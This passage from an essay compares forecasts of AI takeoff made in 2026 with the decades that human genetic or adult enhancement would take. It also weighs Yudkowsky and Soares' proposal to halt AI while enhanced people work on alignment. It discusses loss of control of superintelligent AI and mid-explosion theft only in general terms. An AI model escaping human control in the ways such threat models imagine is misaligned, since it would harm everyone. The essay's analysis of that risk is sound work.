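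Patel accepts that AI has been much better at solving well-defined problems than at inventing new theories. He thinks this matters less in AI research, because companies want methods that work and don't need to know why. One weakness of the comparison is that a computer can often check a proof quickly, while a new training method may need weeks on thousands of chips before anyone knows whether it works in a large model.

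In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like this. He agrees that today's models can't do all office work, because they lack basic ways of learning on the job. His forecast therefore depends on AI research overcoming current models' weaknesses.

Other forecasters also revised their dates that month. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress, meaning a system that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Christiano told Patel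 (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace.

| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |
| 13 November | Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| 16 November | Christiano | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year |
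| 18 November | Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
| 27 November | Kokotajlo | Over 50% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 |
| 27 November | Erdil | About 20% for the same explosion; full automation by 2040 as a median |

These forecasts aren't independent, because several forecasters were reacting to the same METR report. Most of the report's evidence isn't public. If METR has overestimated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, several of the forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

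The forecasts also say when advanced AI will arrive more often than how long takeoff will last. The clearest estimate of length comes from *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would stretch its takeoff to about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was ahead of the scenario on another measure, speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. In either case the takeoff would last months or years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

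### How the routes affect each other

Human enhancement could make AI arrive sooner, as MIRI suggests, but only if the enhanced people are at work before AI can do the research itself. A child conceived in early 2027 would finish training as a scientist in about 2048, eight years after even Erdil's median date for full automation. Better drugs or implants could help sooner, though nothing available now would speed up AI research much. Unless AI progress stalls or governments stop it, genetic enhancement will come too late to affect when AI arrives.

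AI is more likely to speed up biology. It could improve polygenic scores, design safer gene edits and find ways to grow eggs from stem cells. But the child would still have to grow up and train, so a 31-year round would take more than 21 years even if AI cut iterated embryo selection to five months and made the later research instant. By then AI would be finding each new improvement, so the loop could continue without the enhanced scientists.

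AI could speed up routes that don't involve childhood by more. If AI made the research instant, a round of adult gene editing would take three years instead of eight. AI might also help scientists map a brain and build an emulation of it. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, a forum essay from early 2023, thinks advanced AI could do this quickly, but warns that scientists who understood only parts of the brain might use that knowledge to build a new kind of AI before an emulation was finished.

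The essay estimated that people would need about 15 years to upgrade their minds but would lose control of AI in about six. One commenter expected upgraded people to keep up with AI for only weeks or months, because the AI would go on improving while their brains stayed much the same. Enhancement would then be useful mainly for making better decisions at the start. Another commenter saw almost no chance of upgrading minds within 15 years and thought that even 30 years would require radical breakthroughs.

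### Enhancing people first

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the AI race. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose shutting down the leading AI companies and then investing heavily in human enhancement, among other alternatives to AI. The enhanced people would work on the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI that reliably has the goals people intend it to have.

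Yudkowsky and Soares think today's scientists are too easily fooled by their own ideas to solve AI alignment. Alchemists were sure they could turn lead into gold, and survived being wrong, but a mistake about superintelligence could kill everyone. People enhanced to be one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves and know whether a plan would work before trying it. They would also have ordinary human motives, which nobody knows how to guarantee in an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancing researchers might not work, and that it couldn't succeed alongside an AI race because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades.

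In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement, argues that more intelligence would probably make humanity safer, though some people worry that enhancement would increase the danger by producing more people clever enough to build AI. Unless making everyone less intelligent would make humanity safer, he thinks it would be a strange coincidence for today's level to be the safest. He also argues that good outcomes need more new ideas than bad ones, as a surgeon needs far more knowledge to heal a patient than to injure one. He adds that people would have less reason to gamble on AI if millions of geniuses were curing diseases.

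The argument about coincidence is weaker than it looks, because the danger depends on what people work on as well as how clever they are. If enhancement produced ten good AI developers for every good safety researcher, it could increase the danger, even though a less intelligent population would be no safer. Benson-Tilsen replies that it would take a lot of intelligence to fix a society that steers its cleverest people into dangerous work. That may be true, but those people could build the AI before anyone fixed the problem. His point about surgery is better, since building a safe AI probably takes more understanding than building a dangerous one.

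The proposal would require governments to halt AI for a very long time. Even if iterated embryo selection worked tomorrow, the first enhanced scientists would need about 26 years to be born, grow up and train. If they then took ten years to solve the problem, the halt would last 36 years. Gene editing in adults might shorten this, if it works at all. Existing embryo selection adds only a few IQ points, far too little to produce anyone more intelligent than Einstein.

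A halt would also get harder to enforce as computers improved. If the cost of computing halved every two and a half years, it would fall about 4,000-fold in 30 years, and a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000. Inspectors who now need to watch a few huge data centres would have to watch thousands of small companies. A treaty could also limit chip production, but many more industries would then have a reason to oppose it.

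Many people who fear superintelligence would settle for a shorter pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano wants companies to pause work on frontier algorithms until their security and alignment methods are ready. On security, Patel explains that China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Erdil thinks it is still too early to pause. Patel concludes from the debate that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty.

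Enhanced people might also fail to solve alignment. Someone with an IQ of 200 might be no better than anyone else at controlling a mind far beyond their own. Supporters answer that enhanced researchers would only have to give the AI the right goals before it became that powerful. But learning how might require experiments on powerful AI, which the halt would forbid. Other people would also have trouble checking the researchers' solution. Yudkowsky and Soares reject relying on AI to solve alignment partly because nobody could tell whether its answer was safe. An enhanced researcher's answer might be just as hard to follow, though people would have more reason to trust the researcher's motives.

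The speed comparison does show that human enhancement can't outpace AI development. On nearly all the forecasts above, AI would match or surpass the best human scientists before a child conceived today finished school. Anyone who wants enhanced people to guide AI development therefore has to argue for a decades-long halt or for a much faster way to enhance adults.

Comparing AI's speed with the time a child takes to grow up doesn't show whether a halt to AI development would be worth it. People who expect AI to cure their diseases can see its speed as a reason to build it first, while those who expect to lose control of it can see a reason to leave it until last. The choice depends on how dangerous AI is, whether governments could enforce a halt, and what people would lose by waiting.
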